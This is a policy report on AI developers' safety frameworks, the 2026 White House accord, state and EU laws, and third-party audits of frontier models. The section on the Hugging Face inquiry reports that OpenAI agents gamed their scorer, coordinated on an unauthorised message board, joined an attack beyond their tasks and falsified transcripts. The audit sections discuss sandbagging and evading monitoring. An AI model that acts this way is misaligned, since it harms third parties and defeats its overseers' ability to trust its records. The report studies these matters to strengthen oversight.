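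Frameworks also specify who makes the decision, usually senior executives, sometimes with advice from an internal safety group, and they let the company change the policy. Some flexibility is unavoidable because the company is writing rules for capabilities that nobody has seen. But a company can use the same flexibility to lower a standard when meeting it becomes expensive.

### One threshold at three developers

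The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all include a threshold for help with biological or chemical weapons. The table compares these thresholds in the versions published in 2025.

| Developer and version | The model reaches the threshold if it could | What the company must then have | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | Protection against persistent misuse, and against theft of the weights by most attackers | The chief executive and a designated safety officer |
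| OpenAI, April 2025 | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm in set scenarios | A written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable | An internal governance body |

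None of the three definitions gives a test score at which a model crosses the threshold, so two companies could reach different conclusions about the same model. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 is useful because a fixed starting point captures the total increase in danger. If a developer instead compares each new model with whatever is already on the market, each release may add too little danger to cross the threshold, even as the total keeps growing. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and they warn that standards across the industry could weaken together as a result.

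Companies have added safeguards even when their frameworks' thresholds were vague. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it had established that the model needed them, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Both companies spent money on protection because of their frameworks, when no law required it.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, would announce any adjustment, and would make one only if it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk under the framework, intending to address it through usage rules and misuse investigations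 instead.

Google DeepMind mostly widened its framework in 2025. In September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and paid more attention to models that might resist their operators' attempts to direct or shut them down. It also said that whether it adopts the measures may depend on whether other developers do.

Anthropic made the largest change when it replaced its whole policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to stop training or releasing models if it couldn't make them safe enough. Under the new version, Anthropic no longer made that commitment unilaterally. The new version also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic had already narrowed what its security standard required against insiders in May 2025, about a week before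 it first applied that standard.

Anthropic's reasons were that the thresholds had proved hard to judge, governments had been slow to act, and a single company couldn't realistically meet some of the strictest safeguards. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

This last argument may well be right, but it counts against letting a company's promise replace a rule. A developer that will keep to a demanding standard only if its rivals do needs assurance that they will, and a rule that binds them all can provide it. A regulator who had relaxed a requirement in 2025 because of Anthropic's promise to stop would have found less than a year later that the promise no longer existed.

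### Grading the promises

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best practice in the group on every criterion. If one company scores 80% and 10% on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 20% and 60%, their averages are 45% and 40%, but the ceiling is 70%, the average of 80% and 60%. The ceiling for the real frameworks was 54%, three times the median score.

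| Area | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, who checks, what the company discloses | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment: safeguards and their monitoring | 54% | 21% |
| Identification: finding the risks | 47% | 16% |
| Analysis: how much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 39% | 17% |

The ceiling is the most useful number for a regulator because at least one company has already made each of the commitments behind it, which weakens the objection that better commitments are impractical. The gap is widest in governance, where developers can copy arrangements that banks and airlines have used for decades. Yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Even the ceiling is low for risk analysis, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do it well for AI.

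Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Their frameworks tend to use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Many say that the company "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". Some revisions had also weakened earlier commitments, and without a record of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders could not easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks are better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping others hold them to account.

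The standard comes from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents, so a score of 34% is not equivalent to failing an exam. One of the researchers also helped write the risk-management proposal that the criteria follow, and another team might weight them differently. The researchers published their reasoning for all 780 individual scores, so a company can identify exactly which ones it disputes. The most important limitation is that they graded documents, and a company may do more or less than its framework says.

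### Whether companies keep their promises

Regulators therefore need both a good framework and evidence that the company follows it, because a company can break a strong framework or follow a weak one. The developer in the earlier example, which promised a 99% filter, would break its promise if it released its model with a 95% filter. A rival that promised "appropriate safeguards" could release the same model with the same filter without breaking its promise. Counting broken promises would make the vaguer company look more reliable.

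The broadest evidence on compliance concerns an older set of pledges, the voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made to the White House on 21 July 2023. Nine more companies joined later. The commitments include internal and external security testing, sharing information about risks, and protecting systems against insiders and hackers (Akin Gump, *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, 2023).

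Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only about half. The companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The other five must therefore have averaged about 54%, so the low average comes mostly from companies that disclosed nothing relevant.

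Some of those 11 companies may have excellent security. The study could count only what was public, and companies have good reasons not to publish security details that could help thieves. But a regulator then can't tell a company that kept the promise from one that ignored it. A confidential inspection could show the regulator which companies kept it without helping thieves, and it would be a small addition to a pledge.

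Disputes over individual models have been just as hard to resolve. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published safety information about it only weeks later. Sixty British lawmakers accused the company of breaking a pledge it had made in Seoul, while Google said it was honouring its commitments. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had not followed its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company itself rated as highly capable at hacking. The group said the framework required extra safeguards at that rating against the model acting contrary to its developer's wishes. OpenAI denied any breach, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods.

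No one had the job of deciding what the framework meant, so neither side had to persuade anybody. An outside reviewer with access to the company's records could at least say whether the company's interpretation was reasonable and whether staff had adopted it before the release or after the complaint.

### The White House accord

The newest industry-wide pledge is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with leaders of six companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (Greg Brockman) and xAI (Elon Musk). Microsoft and Amazon, which had made the 2023 commitments, attended but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

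The text begins from the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four commitments, which the accord calls layers of controls and audits:

1. Each company will put in place "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that the controls should ensure that models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
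2. An internal team will make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess the same question from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors will oversee this work and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

The accord addresses the area where the frameworks had the most room to improve. Most of the 12 companies had scored zero on internal audit, and the signatories have now promised internal checks, external checks and board oversight. The accord does not address the frameworks' other weaknesses. Its commitments set no capability thresholds or acceptable level of risk, and they don't require a company to hold back a model that fails an assessment. They also set no qualifications for auditors.

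An auditor could therefore report that a company's controls work as intended even if the company set a low target. If a developer sets its filter to stop 80% of dangerous requests and the filter does so, the control passes. The accord lets the company decide whether 80% is enough.

No one can enforce the commitments. Duball found that the White House had announced no mechanism for upholding them, and Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that he also praised the companies' "self-policing". A signatory might still face action under the ordinary law on deceptive claims if it falsely told the public it had kept the accord, but it would probably face only criticism if it openly dropped a commitment.

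The original text gave no dates. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, started work in October and told developers to report incidents. It warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, but Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, still calls the agreement a "nonbinding accord". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates from the White House's statement.

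| Commitment | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | – |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | – |
| Board committee | – | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance |

The dates make the accord much easier to check. On 1 January anyone can ask each of the six companies for its auditor's name, and a company that has none will have missed a public deadline. But as Stan points out, the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies are also to hire them a month before they need to have minimum standards. In February a legislator could know that the companies had hired auditors, written standards and perhaps held meetings, but this would not show whether any safeguard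 works.

### The accord and the stalled bills

The Senate talks on a duty of care had stalled by the day of the signing, but there is little evidence of a causal link between the two events. Trump had said two weeks earlier that existing powers were adequate, and the senators hadn't agreed on a text. The accord was then hardly more than an idea. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports, citing a source, that Zuckerberg began thinking about it during a state dinner the week before the signing.

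The accord could still make it harder to restart the talks. Opponents of a bill can now say that the leading companies have accepted audits without legislation, and in experiments on environmental policy, voluntary programmes weakened support for laws most when a whole industry joined. According to the text, however, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. A senator could take the four commitments, add thresholds and penalties, and ask the companies why they object to being legally required to do what they have promised.

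House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a different explanation for the lack of legislation. He told reporters that technological change had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive", according to Duball. If he is right, Congress might have passed nothing in 2026 even without the accord.

The risk would be greater if Congress used the accord as a reason to override state laws, as the Senate negotiators had planned for certain risks. Developers' unenforceable promises would then replace duties that states can enforce.

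### Arguments for and against self-regulation

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the accord as a path toward a standard of self-regulation for frontier AI. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls it a positive step in many ways, but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

There are good reasons for that view. The companies went from an idea to a signed text in about a week and to dated commitments in little more than two months, faster than any legislature could. They can also revise their controls when a new kind of attack appears, whereas a statute may fix methods that soon go out of date. Because six competitors committed together, none has to fear bearing the cost alone. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he sees the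 accord as balancing regulation with the freedom to innovate. That freedom also covers work on making models safer. A year of voluntary audits could improve a later law, since legislators would know what audits cost and what they find.

Critics doubt that the companies will do enough unless they are forced to. Robin Jia, a computer scientist, questioned putting so much faith in self-policing and said the consequences of incidents would grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only liability, regulation and a change in how developers compete would reduce the harm, because the public suffers the consequences of the companies' unsafe decisions. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

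The critics also have a strong point that some of the steps are not new. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already taking some of them or had promised them before. For example, every company in the accord except xAI had made the 2023 commitments, which included testing by independent experts. The new elements are the board committee, an outside check on the controls themselves and, since December, the dates.

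Both sides could accept a test proposed by BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes for American businesses. Its *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* distinguishes voluntary review, which may help people understand a risk, from independent self-regulation, which helps to manage it. One difference is whether independent parties can assess if a company has met its commitments. The executive order of June 2026, as De Mooy (2026) describes it in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, provides for review in this sense by asking developers to give the government early access to their models. The accord goes further because outside auditors would examine the controls, but they report to the company they are checking.

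AI developers may adopt a stronger form of self-regulation. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in an essay in July, using the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority as his model. That organisation is private, but American brokers must join it, it can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had none of these powers in its early years, and its members improved no faster than other companies.

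### Turning a framework into a legal duty

A legislature can require each developer to publish a safety framework and then hold the company to what it wrote, rather than writing detailed safety rules itself or relying on promises. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, works this way. So does New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027 after amendments that brought it close to California's law. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which can show compliance by signing and following a Code of Practice.

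| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public sees | The framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Much the same | Summaries, where the public needs them; the full documents go to the EU's AI Office |
| False statements | Punishable if they concern catastrophic risk, with an exception for good faith | Punishable | Punishable if the company misleads the AI Office when it asks for information |
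| Breaking the framework | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Outside checks | Not required; the company must say how far it used outside evaluators | Not required | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Audit duties in earlier drafts | Yearly outside audits from 2030, later dropped | Yearly outside audits, later dropped | Outside evaluation stayed in, but with exceptions |

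California's and New York's laws apply these duties to large developers, roughly those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Signing the EU Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must show in some other way that it complies with the binding duties behind the Code. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, although the EU has delayed some other AI duties.

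These laws fix one of the problems the grading study found. Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can still weaken a promise, but it must disclose the change. The ban on false statements also gives a state official a reason to ask for the evidence behind a claim.

Without audits, though, California's attorney general may not know when to question a company's claim that it followed its framework. The office has to rely on whistleblowers, incident reports and outside researchers. SB 53 helps by protecting whistleblowers and requiring developers to report serious incidents, but the state will still tend to learn of a broken promise after something has gone wrong, which may be too late to prevent a catastrophe.

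Punishing breaches of a framework also gives companies a reason to write a vague one. A developer that promises a filter that is 99% effective risks a fine if it achieves 98%, but would risk very little by promising only "suitable measures". Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation under SB 53 remains legally unclear. Legislators can remedy this by specifying what a framework must contain, including measurable thresholds. The EU Code goes furthest toward this, since it sets criteria for frameworks and the AI Office can question companies about their frameworks.

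The size of the fines matters too. If releasing a model three months early is worth $100 million to a developer, a penalty of $1 million will hardly affect the decision, even if it is certain the state will find out. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be €600 million. A large fine might deter breaches, but it would also make lawyers more cautious about what goes into the framework.

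The three laws give a regulator better evidence than the accord does, though none of them turns an announcement into proof that a safeguard works. A false statement under SB 53 can cost the company money, so a developer whose safeguard is failing has more reason not to claim that it works. The same claim is therefore somewhat stronger evidence in a legally required report than in a blog post.

### California's suit against OpenAI

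In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while the company was testing the agents' hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently. In August, it found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

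California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court has yet to rule on these allegations. The company's emails may already contain some of the relevant evidence. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the attack, and that executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without suitable security checks.

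The suit concerns a model breaking into systems in unintended ways, which the accord's first commitment is meant to prevent. OpenAI signed that commitment about ten weeks after the attack. Even if the commitment had existed in June and OpenAI had broken it, the accord would have given nobody a remedy. A lawsuit can lead to penalties or a court order, and it lets the state demand internal test records that a company would not normally show to outsiders.

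A lawsuit is a slow way to find out whether a safeguard worked. California sued four months after the attack, and the case could take years. Duball describes a separate class action in which private plaintiffs allege that the attack violated California's computer fraud law and that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying the agents acted on their own. If courts accept that argument, developers will have a financial reason to test their safeguards properly, whatever they promise in their frameworks.

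## What third-party auditors need to see

The six companies in the White House accord have promised to hire outside auditors, but the accord's four commitments don't specify what those auditors may examine. The auditors' access will largely determine what a regulator can learn from them. An auditor who can only use the public chatbot is in much the same position as the Reuters reporters who tested Grok, while one who can read test logs and question engineers might find that the company left failed tests out of its announcement.

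### Verification, evaluation and audit

Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses an AI system or the organisation running it. In the invented case, an outsider who checks the company's records to confirm that its filter blocked 1,960 of 2,000 prompts is verifying a claim. An outsider who writes 500 new prompts and counts how many get through is evaluating the filter. The company's claim could be true and the filter could still do badly on the new prompts if the company's own prompts were too easy.

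An audit can include both. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, then tells others how far they can rely on them. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues reserve the word for work by third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information. By that definition, the Reuters retest was an evaluation but not an audit.

### Kinds of access

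The table lists kinds of access roughly from shallowest to deepest. For each kind, it gives one claim about the hypothetical filter that an outsider could check and one that they could not.

| Access | Claim it can check | Claim it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | "Our app refuses requests for hacking help." | "We never run the model without the filter." |
| Developer interface, safeguards on and off | "The filter removes three-quarters of the danger the model adds." | "We published every test we ran." |
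| Internal documents and test logs | "The filter passed our own test before release." | "We would have stopped the release if it had failed." |
| Staff interviews | "Our safety staff know how to delay a release." | "The filter stops 99% of attacks." |
| Model internals | "The model was not holding back during our tests." | "Nobody can steal the weights." |
| Continuous monitoring | "We have not loosened the filter since the audit." | "We run no models outside the monitored systems." |

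The developer interface, or API, lets programmers send a model thousands of requests automatically. Auditors need to use it with the safeguards off as well as on, as in the drug-style trial, so they can tell a working filter from a model that doesn't know the answer. Testing without safeguards also gives an upper limit on the danger if every safeguard fails.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators see only the model's outputs and some basic documents. Grey-box access also gives them a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it gave to possible words, and often lets them train the model further. White-box access covers everything, including the weights and training data.

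Black-box testers can try only a limited number of prompts, and their choice of prompts can bias the result. Suppose two models both refuse a dangerous request, but one had a 99.9% chance of refusing and the other 60%. A tester who tries the request once on each model can tell them apart only if they see these probabilities as well as the answers.

Documents describe how a procedure is meant to work, and interviews can show how staff use it. For example, an auditor might ask when a developer's approval procedure last delayed a release, then request the record of that decision. Access to a model's internals helps auditors look for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, though current methods can't rule it out.

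Some things can be monitored less often than others. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, adding reviews after a new release or serious incident, and using automated checks to monitor the live system's behaviour continuously.

### Four assurance levels

Access is of little use to auditors who lack the time and authority to follow up on what they find. Brundage and colleagues combine access, time and authority in their four assurance levels.

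| Level | Duration | What auditors can see | What they do | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions through the developer interface, some documents, the company's written statements | Run their own tests, try to break the safeguards, ask key staff about governance | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
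| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff from several departments | Repeat some of the company's tests, look for sandbagging, compare audited and deployed models | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment, skilled fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant decisions | Monitor continuously, follow major decisions as they happen, account for computing power | Sabotage of the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised chips |
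| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all infrastructure, the chips and the premises | Inspect without notice, verify hardware, use several unconnected teams | Completely new ways to evade checks |

Auditors at the first two levels can find errors. At the second they can also detect carelessness and cherry-picked test results, but they still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. Auditors at the third level should be able to detect most deliberate deception, and those at the fourth should be able to detect it even if the company is highly motivated and has great resources.

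Auditors can look for some things a company hasn't disclosed, such as a secretly trained frontier model, by accounting for its computing power, because training one takes so much computation. Suppose a company's chips could do 100 units of work in three months, the auditors can trace 96 of them in its records, and training a frontier model takes at least ten. If the auditors know about all the company's chips, they can conclude that it didn't secretly train another frontier model in that period.

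In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues said that some recent assessments had reached the first level. They expected the second to become feasible by the middle of the year if the industry invested in protecting secrets and standardising methods. They thought the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only with significant investment. They roughly estimated that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommended the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

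Progress since then has been uneven. In May, Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for access and called developers' decisions about access ad hoc. An inquiry at OpenAI in August had several features of the second level, including interviews and unredacted records, but it covered one incident and took six days on site.

### Matching the level to the decision

Brundage and colleagues leave open which level suits which regulatory decision. The matching below is our inference from what auditors at each level can miss.

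| Decision | Lowest suitable level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt a developer from a minor reporting duty | 1 | A mistake would do little harm, and the agency could quickly restore the duty. |
| Accept a filter in place of one narrow test for a year | 2 | The agency would be relying on the company's own results, so someone must repeat a sample and look for selective reporting. |
| Drop compulsory pre-release testing | 3 | The company would have the most to gain from concealment, and the agency would lose its own way of finding out. |

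A minor exemption rarely justifies an audit of its own. If the exemption saves the developer $100,000 a year, even a $300,000 audit would take three years to pay for itself. The agency should accept a recent audit that the developer commissioned for another purpose, if it covers the relevant claim.

The last row implies that if third-level audits aren't yet available, no audit can currently justify dropping pre-release tests altogether. Developers could reasonably complain that the agency is asking for an audit they can't buy. But they can still release their models by passing the tests, and a second-level audit could justify dropping tests that duplicate the company's own work. The agency should also accept a lower level of audit where the tests guard only against modest, reversible harm.

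### What outsiders have found

Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues report that testing by the institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety issues that the developers fixed before release. The developers had their own safety teams, so the outside testers probably noticed problems those teams had missed or underrated. The fixes don't show how many other problems remained.

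The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' own industry body, also reports in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that when outsiders repeat a company's tests, they often find subtle but important problems, such as errors in the original testing or scores that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt. This is stronger evidence than the same statement from a company that sells audits, because the forum is describing problems with its own members' tests.

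Outsiders can discover some problems without privileged access. In early 2025, for example, independent researchers found a flaw that could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data. Other conclusions depend heavily on the company's cooperation. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its review of OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. METR used AI to examine the model's reasoning, which helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming. METR also detected many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident in these results, so that confidence rested partly on OpenAI's honesty and on how well its staff understood their own systems.

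### The Hugging Face inquiry

METR gained much deeper access a year later, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Two METR staff and one person from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On three visits to OpenAI, they studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models.

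The agents had been taking a hacking test, and many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. It also concluded that agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. An outsider who saw only the damage to Hugging Face could hardly have established any of this.

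The inquiry also shows how much an auditor's findings depend on who selects the data. At first, METR had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. METR then tried to trace 100 random messages to their senders, and estimated that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on that board. The return visits led METR to expand and revise its findings significantly.

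Even complete logs can mislead. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they researched how to alter the text. METR estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of commands. The successful alterations it found were small experiments and easy to spot, but it could not rule out others. A regulator should therefore ask whether the developer stores its logs somewhere the model can't reach.

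METR could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and made unavailable even to its own researchers. METR also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so it had to request data. The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security breach, OpenAI's planned repairs and everything after 13 July, including a further compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

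Most of the transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered some of the agents on the message board. METR found that its own agents were often unreliable and expected that some of their errors remained. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, though METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had affected some drafting decisions, but it stood by its substantive findings.

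OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A section heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that its production guardrails "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". METR had not seen the account before publication and did not check its claims. Readers who know that independent experts investigated the incident could easily assume that those experts had also confirmed the claim about the guardrails.

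An auditor could test the claim by running those guardrails on the incident transcripts and on a large sample of ordinary work. Suppose they flagged 95% of the incident transcripts but also 20% of the ordinary ones. A company running 10,000 agents a day would get about 2,000 false alarms, and its staff might soon ignore them. The auditor would also need to know how early the alarms came, because an alert raised after an attack is over can't prevent it.

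### Developers' objections and the proposed answers

Developers have good reason to worry about theft. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the model's weights ended up on a public file-sharing network. A company that grants access to its most valuable files risks a loss that may far exceed the audit fee.

The RUSI taskforce, which Google supported and which consulted 39 experts, tried to match protections to risks. Hurel and colleagues rate permission to alter a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, and ordinary queries and evaluation results as the least dangerous overall. To protect weights, they suggest logging, security screening of personnel, and secure computing environments that prevent export. To protect trade secrets, they suggest sharing only what an evaluator needs and requiring evaluators to destroy the data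 afterwards. Accounts should expire automatically when the work ends.

Brundage and colleagues add that auditors can work at the company's premises, as METR did, or divide sensitive material so that no one person sees it all. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried a system that keeps the model secret from the testers and the tests secret from the company. So far they have used it only on small systems that weren't in production, so it is promising but unproven at full scale.

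A detailed account of how to defeat a filter could help attackers. Hurel and colleagues recommend agreements on responsible disclosure and a deadline, in hours, for telling the developer about newly discovered dangerous capabilities. A regulator would usually need the failure rate and an expert judgment of how serious the failures are, but not the prompts. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full report to the board and, in some cases, the regulator.

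To limit costs, the Frontier Model Forum suggests repeating a full set of tests only when resources allow and the risk is high. Otherwise, assessors should focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. This is sensible as long as the assessors choose which results to examine. To limit delay, a developer can bring in reviewers while it is still designing its tests, which the forum considers the most useful time to involve them. Someone would still have to test the final version, so outside review will sometimes delay a release.

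### Where the proposals conflict

The forum recommends outside assessment "where appropriate" and says developers choose its timing and depth. Brundage and colleagues want frontier AI to routinely undergo at least a first-level audit. The forum also accepts that sufficiently independent internal staff can do some of the open-ended testing, but Brundage and colleagues don't consider a company's internal auditors independent enough to give credible assurance on their own.

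The sharpest disagreement is over how much developers should show auditors. The forum wants assessors to receive the minimum information necessary, with protection for weights and training data. Hurel and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to request only the access their task requires, and they decline to define "sufficient access", a phrase from the EU's Code of Practice. Brundage and colleagues specify access for each level. They also want auditors to be able to widen an inquiry as problems emerge, because a narrow scope can let a company technically meet a commitment while a critical risk goes unexamined.

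Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers review the pattern of evaluators' queries to detect theft. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that stop developers from observing the tests, since they could otherwise train their models on them. An independent party could reconcile these aims by monitoring the queries and alerting the developer only to signs of theft.

Minimal access makes sense when a developer wants a second opinion on one test. But Brundage and colleagues have the better argument when the developer is asking for a lighter rule, because a company that sets the limits of an audit also decides what the regulator can learn. Both sides have a stake in the question. The forum represents developers, and several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and might benefit from a larger market for audits.

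### The executive order of June 2026

Governments can also examine models themselves. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), told agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", which may happen before the public release. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

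An earlier draft asked for 90 days. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the administration dropped that version after the industry complained of overregulation. Thirty days is about the length of a short first-level audit, while 90 might have allowed some second-level work. But three months is a long delay in this industry, and it would have held up careful developers too.

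The order covers only models' cybersecurity capabilities. A company that completes the process has not shown that its filter works, or anything about biological weapons. Legislators shouldn't treat participation as a substitute for an audit of safeguards.

They also had little way to judge the process. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House said in early August that the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reported that officials would share the details only with companies that attended a closed meeting, and that the framework left out models with public weights. Five Democratic senators had asked for the criteria. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, doubted that the process was really voluntary, since a company could hardly refuse once the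 White House saw a security risk in its model. In June, for instance, an export control directive had forced Anthropic to take two models offline.

On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other organisations, ranging from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, asked the president to publish the framework. They argued in their letter that secrecy weakened public accountability, disadvantaged smaller and open-source developers, and left Congress without information it needed to write a law. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that month that the framework was still unpublished.

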